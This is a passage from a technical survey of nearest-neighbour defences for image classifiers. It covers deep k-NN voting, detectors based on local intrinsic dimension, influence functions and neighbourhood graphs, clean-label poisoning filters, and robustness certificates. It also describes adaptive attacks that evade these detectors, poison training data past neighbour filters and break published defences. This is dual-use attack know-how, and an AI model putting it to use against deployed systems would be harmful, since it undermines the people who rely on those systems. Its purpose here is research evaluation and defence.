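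Dubey and colleagues also designed two attacks for an adversary who knows about the search. The stronger one moves the input's representation away from those of its original neighbours. When the attacker had access to the defender's database, these attacks left the defence with only limited robustness. They were less effective when the attacker had a smaller database or one that shared few images with the defender's. Dubey and colleagues admitted that this protection relies on secrecy, but argued that an attacker would struggle to collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

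That argument may overestimate the value of secrecy. Their attack pushes the input away from particular photographs, so it works better when the attacker has those photographs. An attacker who knows the network's weights could instead choose any photograph of another class and alter the input to imitate its late-layer representation, as Sabour and colleagues did in 2016. A secret database of a billion varied images would probably contain similar photographs, which would also support the wrong label.

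### The 2020 re-test

In their 2020 study, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked both schemes with the method that updates its thresholds and guide samples as it runs. They tested each scheme on a normal MNIST network and on one adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then the average l2 change needed to cause misclassification.

| Classifier | Normal network | Adversarially trained network |
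|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 98.78%, 1.40 | 96.47%, 2.83 |
| Deep k-NN | 98.77%, 1.75 | 97.73%, 2.46 |
| Single-layer k-NN | 99.10%, 1.52 | 98.71%, 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme | 98.38%, 1.26 | 96.80%, 2.40 |

On the normal network, the older attack needed a change of 2.10 to fool single-layer k-NN and 2.01 to fool Dubey and colleagues' scheme. The new attack needed only 1.52 and 1.26, so Dubey and colleagues' scheme was slightly easier to fool than the undefended network. On the adversarially trained network, fooling any of the voting schemes took a smaller change than fooling the network itself.

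The single-layer classifier used $k=5$ here instead of 75, so its 2.30 does not directly replace the earlier 3.04. The study did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment. It also tested Dubey and colleagues' scheme under conditions far from its intended use, with the MNIST training set as the database and equal weight for all neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner noted that they had not evaluated the scheme on ImageNet and could not conclude that it would fail there.

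Single-layer k-NN recovered 2.2 points of clean accuracy compared with the adversarially trained network alone, but an attacker could fool it with a 19% smaller change. Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget might give a similar trade-off without stored data. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal clean accuracy.

### Adversarial examples among the neighbours

Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed DAEkNN, which gives the defender a second database. It contains an adversarial copy of every training image, with the correct label. At each chosen layer, the classifier takes one vote among clean neighbours and another among adversarial ones. If $D_b$ and $D_a$ are the input's distances to the two groups of neighbours, the adversarial vote has the weight

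$$\omega_a = \frac{e^{D_b}}{e^{D_a}+e^{D_b}}$$

and the clean vote has the rest. With $D_a=1$ and $D_b=2$, the adversarial neighbours are closer and get a weight of 0.73.

The network itself is adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Chen and Hero tested the components separately, using ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, normal network | 91.78% | 0.06% |
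| DAEkNN, normal network | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained network | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| DAEkNN, adversarially trained network | 78.44% | 50.48% |

The stored adversarial examples added only 3.8 points to the accuracy of deep k-NN on the same network. The vote appears to have added 15 points, but PGD attacked the network's final output and did not take the neighbours into account, so the result shows how well the vote resists an attack that did not target it. The 3.8-point gain is also open to doubt, because storing adversarial examples usually made 1-NN less robust against Yang and colleagues' exact attack.

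### A soft vote for attack and training

Members of the same group then built an attack aimed at the vote. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, introduced the adversarial soft k-NN loss, a smooth measure of how badly the neighbours support the true class $y$. For every class $c$, the attacker takes the $K$ training points closest to the original input and computes their average cosine similarity $A_c$ to the altered input in latent space. The loss is

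$$L_{\text{ask}} = -\log\frac{e^{A_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{A_c/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose there are two classes with average similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the true class being the closer. With $\tau=0.03$, the loss is about 0.04. If the attacker makes the similarities equal, it rises to 0.69. The attack increases this loss by projected gradient steps, so it moves the input away from its own class and towards the others at the same time.

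The ASK attack was much stronger than earlier attacks against deep k-NN on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and votes at two layers, it reduced accuracy to 41.0%, compared with 54.9% for an earlier heuristic attack and 54.1% for the attack using Li and colleagues' learned stand-in. Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours had the same label for 87% of the images that the ASK attack failed on, but for only 23% of those it changed successfully.

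The attack can work without knowledge of the exact settings of the vote. Accuracy was between 49% and 55% when the attacker targeted a different layer from the one the defender used for voting, compared with 35% to 37% when the layers matched. Attacking both layers at once reduced accuracy to below 39%, whichever of the two the defender used.

The corresponding defence trains on two adversarial versions of each image. The first increases the network's ordinary loss, and the second increases the ASK loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce both. Wang and colleagues compared the result with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

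| What decides the label, and the attack | Adversarial training | ASK training |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output, PGD | 31.7% | 40.4% |
| Vote at the third block of layers, ASK attack | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Vote at the fourth block, ASK attack | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Vote at both, ASK attack | 41.0% | 45.9% |

On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, ASK training improved the two-layer vote by 1.3 points and the network's own output by 10.3. On both datasets, the network gained more than the two-layer vote did. The benefit comes largely from better representations, and a defender who uses ASK training can keep that benefit without storing any neighbours.

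### Whether the vote adds anything to robust features

The CIFAR-10 table may not contradict the MNIST re-test, even though every vote beats the network's output by more than two points. PGD follows the network's exact gradient, while the ASK attack only approximates the vote. Earlier approximations overestimated the same classifier's robustness by 13 points or more, so a better attack could well remove the remaining advantage of 2 to 9 points.

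The baseline was also weak, because the adversarially trained network in the ASK experiments was trained with a budget of 4/255, half that used in the test. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at 8/255, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD in 2017, about the same as the best vote after ASK training. The architectures differ, but a defender could probably gain as much by choosing a suitable training budget as by adding the vote. On present evidence, most of these classifiers' robustness comes from robust features, and the vote adds no reliable benefit.

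Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the decision rule affects robustness. In one experiment, Wang replaced a network's last linear layer with a rule that picks the class whose centre is closest in l2 distance. After normal training, this version kept high accuracy under small perturbations that ruined the linear version. Wang's explanation is that a change in the representation usually alters a distance by a smaller proportion than it alters a linear score.

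Proportional changes do not determine the label, however. For a representation $z$ and class centre $w_c$,

$$\|z-w_c\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 - 2\,z\cdot w_c + \|w_c\|_2^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the class with the closest centre is also the one with the highest value of $z\cdot w_c - \|w_c\|_2^2/2$, which is a linear score with an offset. On fixed representations, a rule with one centre per class therefore has the same kind of flat boundary as a linear layer. Any advantage must come from where the boundary lies or from the representations that the network learns alongside it.

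Wang's full method recalculates part of each class centre from the predictions for the current batch of images. It reportedly improves several adversarially trained models. Because the recalculation interferes with gradients, Wang tested the method on adversarial examples made by attacking smoother substitute models. Such tests can again overestimate robustness if the substitutes are poor.

### Certificates for neighbours

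A certificate avoids this dependence on attacks by giving a radius around an input within which no perturbation, in a stated norm, can change the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which this radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

In their 2019 paper on single-layer k-NN, Sitawarin and Wagner certified a 1-NN classifier on an autoencoder whose encoder had a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the guaranteed radius half the latent margin. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at four depths of the encoder, starting with the raw pixels.

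| Where 1-NN measures distance | Clean accuracy | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 35.1% | 0.1% |

The certificate was strongest without a network. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can preserve or shrink distances, and each layer of this one shrank the gap between classes. Using three layers raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but removed almost the entire certificate at radius 1. The classifier was also nearly two points less accurate than an ordinary network.

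The bound is conservative. An attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, but the average certified radius was 0.86. The average smallest successful change lies between these numbers.

Larger votes are harder to certify. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026), which concerns learned distance functions, proves that the $k$ nearest neighbours stay the same if

$$2\kappa\,\|\delta\|_2 < d_{(k+1)} - d_{(k)}$$

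Here $\kappa$ limits how fast the distances can change, and $d_{(k)}$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. In a large training set, the 75th and 76th neighbours are usually almost equally far away, so the radius is close to zero. The condition also ignores labels, so it fails when two neighbours of the same class might swap places, even though the swap would not affect the vote.

### Learned prototypes

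A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few learned examples per class instead of the whole training set. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, improved the certificate by using the exact position of the boundary. With l2 distance, the points equally far from a correct prototype and a wrong one form a flat surface. If an input is $a$ away from the correct prototype and $b$ away from the wrong one, and the two prototypes are $D$ apart, the input's distance from this surface is

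$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D}$$

Suppose $a=2$ and $b=5$, and the prototypes lie in perpendicular directions from the input, so that $D=\sqrt{29}\approx 5.39$. Half the difference in distance gives a radius of 1.5, but the formula gives 1.95. The two radii are equal only when the input lies on the line between the prototypes.

The same classifier can be certified in other norms, because the distance to the flat surface is easy to compute in each of them. Voráček and Hein also excluded perturbations that push a pixel outside its valid range, which increases the radius further. Computing the exact radius is tractable for classifiers that use l2 distance, but NP-hard for most combinations of other distances and budgets.

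*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that its MNIST classifier had 97.3% clean accuracy and 96.2% certified accuracy at an l1 budget of 1. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all changes, so this budget is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. At an l2 radius of 1.58, the classifier's certified accuracy was about six percentage points higher than that of an earlier prototype classifier.

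On CIFAR-10, where prototypes in pixel space are not competitive, Voráček and Hein measured distance with LPIPS, which compares the activations of a fixed network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Their classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network reached 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under an actual attack with the same kind of budget.

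That certificate covers changes that are small in LPIPS distance, which may not include all changes that are small in l2 or l-infinity. The network behind LPIPS has no useful bound on how much it can amplify a change to its input, so a tiny change to the pixels may produce a large LPIPS distance and fall outside the certified radius, even if no person could see it.

### Lipschitz training without a certificate

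Khan, Gehring and Paaßen tried to obtain the advantages of prototypes in the latent space of a trained network. For each training image $x$, they add random noise to get a neighbour $x'$ and penalise the network if it stretches the distance between them by more than a target $L$:

$$\max\big\{0,\; \|h(x)-h(x')\|_2^2 - L^2\|x-x'\|_2^2\big\}$$

They then freeze the network and learn one prototype per class. The method takes much less computation than adversarial training because random noise needs no search. With $L=0.032$, the MNIST classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.20, while the accuracy of every network trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. For the prototype classifiers, the average l2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93.

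Under the same attack, the improvement on harder images was small or absent. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.194 both with and without the penalty, while clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5%. On Imagenette, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.414, an increase within the variation between runs, and clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%.

Khan and colleagues describe these results as empirical, not certified. The trained networks still missed the target for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so a certificate could not use $L$ as a Lipschitz constant. Even if every sampled pair had met the target, that would not certify the networks, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction, which an attacker looks for. Khan and colleagues also ran PGD from only one random start and did not use AutoAttack.

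Enforcing the target more strictly greatly reduces clean accuracy. When Khan and colleagues increased the penalty's weight a hundredfold on Imagenette, the share of violations fell from 98% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

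## Using neighbours to filter test inputs and training data

A defender can also use neighbours only to decide which data to accept, without changing the network's predictions. The defender can try to reject adversarial examples at prediction time, for example by rejecting inputs whose deep k-NN credibility is below a threshold, or try to remove poisons before training. Poisons are images that an attacker has planted in the training data.

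### Local intrinsic dimension as a detector

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector that uses the distances to an input's neighbours and ignores their labels. It relies on local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in latent space, the estimate is

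$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing the largest distance by each distance gives 4, 2, 1.33 and 1, whose natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0. These add up to 2.37, and dividing the number of neighbours by this sum gives the estimate, $4/2.37 \approx 1.7$. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance would not change it.

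Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher dimension estimates. A perturbation tends to push an image off the low-dimensional surface of its class, so its neighbours probably come from the surfaces of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one does. The distances to its neighbours also become more alike. In the earlier example, moving the image 3 units straight off the surface that contains its four neighbours changes the distances to 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and raises the estimate to 4.2.

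Simpler measures of density can fail to distinguish adversarial points from ordinary ones, even when their estimated local dimensions differ. Ma and colleagues gave an example where an ordinary point and an adversarial one had the same number of nearby neighbours and the same mean distance to them, but the estimated dimension was 1.53 for the ordinary point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

Ma and colleagues' detector estimates the dimension at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images. A logistic regression combines the estimates into one score. They trained it on ordinary, noisy and adversarial images, labelling the noisy ones as harmless. They measured the detector's performance by the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random harmless image. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.9%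 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 82.4% for FGSM. A detector trained only on FGSM still reached 93.3% on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. They added the estimated dimension to Carlini and Wagner's objective so that the attack would lower the dimension while changing the label. Even when the detector used only one layer, the attack failed on every MNIST image, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images.

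### The 2018 re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner's attack can use perturbations of any size, so Athalye and colleagues took its failure as a sign of gradient masking. The gradient of the estimated dimension depends only on the current neighbours, so following it may not lead towards a point where different neighbours would give a low estimate.

Athalye and colleagues got round the problem by attacking the network alone and continuing until the wrong label had a large lead. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the network's accuracy to 2% within an l-infinity budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

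Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also varied the attack's confidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and concluded that local intrinsic dimensionality has limited value. They found it ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network, so an attacker may not need the defender's weights.

A likely reason is that a standard Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where neighbours from different classes mix. If the attack continues, the image may end up among training points of the wrong class, where its surroundings look normal. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 against a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps, and they thought this attack probably carried images well beyond the boundary.

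Ma and colleagues presented their detector mainly as a way to study adversarial examples and left the effect of attack confidence to future work.

### Why good detection rates can mislead

Each image usually has many adversarial examples within the budget. A standard attack returns one of them, chosen without regard to the detector's statistic $T$. The AUC describes how high $T$ tends to be for the examples that this particular attack finds. An attacker who knows the detector can look for the exception instead:

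$$\min_{\delta}\; T(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\; \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

An attacker can evade the detector if any adversarial example around the image has a statistic below the detector's threshold. Suppose 99.9% of the adversarial examples around each image have a statistic above the threshold. The detector would catch an attack that picked among all of them at random 99.9% of the time, but it would never catch an attacker who could find the remaining 0.1%.

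A logistic regression detector trained on the output of one attack may also learn features specific to that attack, such as how far past the decision boundary its examples usually lie. Testing on other standard attacks can reveal this, but it cannot rule out that the detector misses some adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

A detector may still help if the attacker needs a larger perturbation to pass it as well as fool the network. Showing this requires comparing the smallest perturbation that fools the network with the smallest one that also passes the detector, using a strong attack to find each.

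### Influence functions

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compare an input's neighbours with the training images that did most to produce its prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on input $x$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to example $z$:

$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

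Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss, so $z$ is helpful to the prediction. The most helpful training examples for an ordinary image are usually also its close neighbours in latent space, but they tend to be further away when the image is adversarial. The detector finds the most helpful and most harmful examples, records their distances and their ranks among the neighbours, and feeds these numbers to a logistic regression.

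On CIFAR-10, the method's AUC was between 95.1% and 99.96% for six standard attacks. Results varied more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the AUC was 96.6% for PGD but below 78% for two other attacks. Most of the information came from one feature, the distance to the most helpful examples. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, that feature alone had an AUC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four features together. The method is slow because it needs a separate influence calculation for every training example each time it checks a new input. To save time, Cohen and colleagues calculated influence on the test inputs for only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

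Cohen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and has the training data but lacks the detector's parameters. They added the latent distances between the altered image and the training examples most helpful to the original image to Carlini and Wagner's objective. Detection accuracy on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that the detector was robust to white-box attacks.

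The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Most examples helpful to the original image presumably have the true label, so the attack pulls the image back towards the right class while pushing the network to choose a wrong one. It would make more sense to move the image towards examples that are helpful to the wrong label. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their objective was a substitute, adopted because they could not differentiate through the neighbour search.

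The same attack only reduced the accuracy of a detector based on local intrinsic dimension from 91.43% to 89.74%, although Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to evade such a detector almost every time. Since the attack did not expose a known weakness, it is unlikely to have exposed any weaknesses in the new detector.

### Neighbourhood graphs

Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, use the relationships between an input's neighbours. Their reference set contains ordinary images and adversarial copies of them. For each input, the method collects nearby reference images and some of those images' own neighbours, and connects them all to the input in a small graph. A learned function of latent distance determines which other pairs to connect. A graph attention network, which combines information along the edges, then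 classifies the graph as ordinary or adversarial.

The detector needs adversarial examples for training, and its performance depends heavily on which attack produced them. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack in the test | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| PGD | 91.4% | 63.1% |
| AutoAttack | 84.0% | 58.5% |

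When trained only on Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector was not much better than guessing at detecting AutoAttack. It generalised better on ImageNet, with an AUC of 89.6% for PGD.

Abusnaina and colleagues also designed an attack that pushes the image away from the adversarial examples in its graph and rebuilds the graph at every step. The detection AUC for this attack was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on ImageNet, slightly higher than the 86.1% for the plain Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 detector was much worse at detecting AutoAttack, which ignores the graph.

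As in Cohen and colleagues' test, the attacker did not have the detector's parameters. An attacker who had them could replace the hard rule for connecting images with a smooth function of distance, then follow the gradient of the graph network's output. A determined attacker would therefore probably reduce the AUCs far below the reported values.

### Clean-label poisoning

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses neighbours to defend against data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training set and leaves the test input alone. Its method has almost the same name as Papernot and McDaniel's but a different purpose. A clean-label attack adds images that look normal and have labels a person would accept, but that cause the trained network to misclassify one particular test image, the target. The attacker does not need to control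 the labelling and could post the images online, where someone collecting training data might find them.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, traces poisoning through latent space to a 2018 attack called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label a certain photograph of an aeroplane "frog". Starting from a photograph of a frog, $x_b$, the attacker solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

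where $x_t$ is the aeroplane and $\phi$ gives the representation at the last hidden layer. The result $x_p$ still looks like a frog, but its representation lies close to the aeroplane's. When the network learns to label the poisons "frog", its decision boundary shifts and the aeroplane ends up on the wrong side.

The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. A linear last layer assigns each class a convex region, so if it labels every poison "frog", it must also label the target "frog". The attacker does not have to match the target's representation exactly, which makes it easier to poison a network whose weights are unknown.

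### Removing points that disagree with their neighbours

Peri and colleagues' filter runs before training:

1. It computes the representation of every training image at the last hidden layer.
2. For each image, it finds the $k$ nearest other training images by Euclidean distance.
3. It keeps the image if its label is the most common one among those neighbours, or ties for most common, and otherwise removes it.

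Using neighbours to filter training data is a much older idea than deep learning. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, mention a rule from 1972 that removes any training example whose label differs from the majority of its three nearest neighbours.

A poisoned frog has to lie near the aeroplane in latent space to work, but this also lets the filter catch it, because most of its neighbours are then ordinary aeroplanes. With five poisons and $k=50$, at most four of a poison's neighbours are other poisons. If the other 46 are aeroplanes, the filter removes the poison.

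If $k$ is only 3, five tightly clustered poisons could all pass the filter, because each one's neighbours would be other poisons. Peri and colleagues recommend more than twice as many neighbours as there are poisons, so that the poisons cannot form a majority. Because the defender does not know how many poisons there are, Peri and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Accuracy on clean test images fell slightly when $k$ was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times as large. An ordinary image in a class of 50 has only 49 others to support it, so if $k$ is 99 or more, its neighbours can include all 50 images of a nearby class, which outnumber them.

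Peri and colleagues tested feature collision with 16 sets of 50 poisons and the convex polytope attack with 102 sets of five. They included only sets that had worked against an undefended network. For comparison, they tried a filter that removes the images furthest from the centre of their class, and ordinary adversarial training. The results are for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks prevented | Test accuracy |
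|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Neighbour filter, $k=5{,}000$ | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Convex polytope | Neighbour filter, $k=50$ | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Convex polytope | Adversarial training | – | – | 98.6% | 85.2% |

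In both $k$-NN experiments, $k$ equalled the number of images per class. In the convex polytope test, the neighbour filter worked on all eight architectures, but the attacker did not know the victim model's weights.

These results depend on having a network trained without poisons. Peri and colleagues first trained each network on clean data, then used it to filter the images for a final round of training. If the poisons had been present from the start, they could have influenced the representations that the filter relies on.

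The filter also needs enough images of the target's class. When that class had less than 70% as many images as the others, the filter prevented fewer attacks. Peri and colleagues solved this by copying images in the smaller classes until all classes were the same size, which brought the filter's success rate close to 100% again.

### Poisons that pass the filter

None of the poisons in these tests was designed with the filter in mind. Peri and colleagues described their method as a baseline that shows the need for more adaptive attacks, and warned that the method may work less well if poisons do not cluster near the target's class.

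*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger clean-label attack, tested the filter again and found that it still caught every poison when $k$ was about twice the number of poisons. But when the poisons outnumbered the images of the target's class in the final training set, most of them went undetected and the attack worked, because the poisons near the target had each other as neighbours with matching labels. The filter was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the training classes, because there was no cluster of ordinary images around it to outvote the poisons.

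Copying images in the smaller classes until they match the largest class in size may prevent the first of these failures. If all poisons have the same label, the target's class is then at least as large as the poisons and the clean images with that label combined, so the poisons no longer outnumber it. Copying does not help when the target belongs to none of the classes.

Catching every poison can also mean losing many clean images when the training set is small. In one *Bullseye Polytope* experiment, the filter caught every poison only with $k$ above 150, and it then removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

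Using more poisons is a crude way for an attacker to adapt to a defence. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which proposes a form of adversarial training against poisoning, notes that researchers have tested poisoning defences against adaptive attacks less rigorously than defences against adversarial examples. The most effective attack it reports on its own defence is to train the attacker's copy of the network with the same defence and settings before making the poisons.

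The attacker could similarly run the neighbour filter while making the poisons and penalise any that fail. The smooth vote count that Sitawarin and Wagner used against deep k-NN would provide a gradient. The attack is difficult because each poison must be close to the target and still have enough neighbours with its own label. The attacker could choose a target near the boundary between two classes, where the neighbours are already mixed, or use some poisons only as neighbours for the others.

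### Certificates against poisoning

For a plain k-NN classifier, Jia and colleagues proved how many poisons a prediction can withstand. Their attacker may add, remove or change up to $e$ training examples in any way, including their labels. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up. The prediction stays the same as long as

$$e \le \left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

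where $t$ is 1 if the winning label would also win a tie and 0 otherwise. Each poison can replace at most one neighbour, so at worst it takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With 3,000 votes against 1,000, for example, the prediction withstands 999 poisons, or 1,000 if the winner also wins ties.

Certifying a prediction against many poisoned training examples requires many neighbours, because even a unanimous vote with $k=75$ can withstand only 37. Jia and colleagues used $k=5{,}000$, and found that larger values of $k$ reduce accuracy on clean data but make accuracy fall more slowly as the number of poisoned examples rises.

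They also certified a vote among all training points within a fixed radius. Here, an attacker may be able to change either of two predictions but not both. If the two predicted labels differ, removing a training example can take a vote away from only one label, so the attacker has to divide the removals between the two. This argument does not work for k-NN, where adding a nearby point also pushes out an existing neighbour.

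With 1,000 poisons on MNIST, the fixed-radius vote had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than another method that trains networks on separate parts of the data. Those methods take a vote among many trained classifiers, and a single poison can corrupt several of them, whereas it corrupts at most one voter in a neighbour vote.

The certificate requires that poisons cannot change the distances between the other images. Jia and colleagues therefore used a fixed formula to describe the edges in each image, because an attacker might also have poisoned a trained network. When they replaced the formula with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, k-NN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons rose by 43.0%. This result assumes that CLIP's training data was not poisoned. If the network is trained on the same data that k-NN uses to vote,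 one poison can change every image's representation and the bound no longer holds.

The certificate also does not cover Peri and colleagues' full defence. Their filter takes a neighbour vote on each training image, so with fixed representations the bound sets a minimum on the number of poisons an attacker needs to get a particular clean image removed. If 46 of its 50 neighbours share its label and four have another, the attacker needs at least 22 poisons, because 21 would only produce a tie and the filter keeps tied images. But the final prediction comes from a network trained on the images that pass the filter, and the bound does not limit how much a single remaining poison can change that network.

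## How these defences are tested

Few neighbour-based defences have a robustness certificate, so most of the evidence about them comes from attacks. An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) treat such failures as a debugging problem in *Indicators of Attack Failure*.

### Why attacks fail

A vote among neighbours has a zero gradient almost everywhere, but an ordinary network can also lose its useful gradients through unintended numerical instability. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined computed log(exp(y)), which equals y in theory but made the gradients unstable in practice. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

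Gradients can also be nonzero and still useless. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence from 2020, keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept, so the loss stays roughly constant over a short distance and then jumps. The gradient gives no information about the loss beyond the jump.

The original evaluation of k-WTA used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without steady progress. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image to smooth out the jumps in the loss. With 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-WTA would have given a much more robust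 network, because adversarial training does little when its attack cannot find adversarial examples.

The designers had also tried a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network, and had described it as the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if their training starts from different weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of 40% robust accuracy, for example. A successful transfer attack is still good evidence of vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues used perturbations made on public image models in two kinds of attack on six commercial models, with success rates of 22% to 100%.

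An attack can also optimise the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Suppose an attack on a neighbour vote minimises the average distance to two guide samples, each of which counts as a vote if it is within distance 1. Distances of 0.9 and 3 give one vote and an average of 1.95. Two distances of 1.5 give a lower average but no votes, so even a perfect optimiser could weaken this attack.

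### Building an adaptive attack

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose. They found that designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

In their own procedure, they first read the defence's paper and code for likely weak points. They then run something close to plain gradient descent on the simplest consistent loss they can find. If the whole defence is differentiable, they attack all of it at once. If it has many components, they look for the one or two that decide the outcome. If gradient descent stalls, they may switch to an attack that uses only the model's scores or labels. They add complexity only after a simpler attack has failed, because it is easier to work out why a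 simple attack failed.

One loss that worked against several detectors comes from the guide-image method of Sabour and colleagues. The attacker minimises the distance between the altered image's representation and that of an unaltered image of another class. This method is particularly well suited to attacking neighbour-based detectors, because an exact match at every layer the detector uses would give the two images the same neighbours, credibility and estimated local dimension, and no threshold could separate them. In practice, the match is only approximate, especially at early layers.

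Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to defeat *The Odds are Odd*, a detector from 2019 that adds random noise to the input and measures how the network's scores change. Let $m(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over some other class. The detector computes

$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[m(x+\eta)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, and rejects the input if the lead shrinks too much for any of the other classes. In an invented example, an ordinary image has a lead of 8, which falls to 7 under noise. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just across the decision boundary with a lead of 0.1, and noise pushes the image back to a lead of −5, a fall of 5.1. PGD produces an excessive lead of 40, which might fall to 25. The detector catches both because their leads fall by much more than 1.

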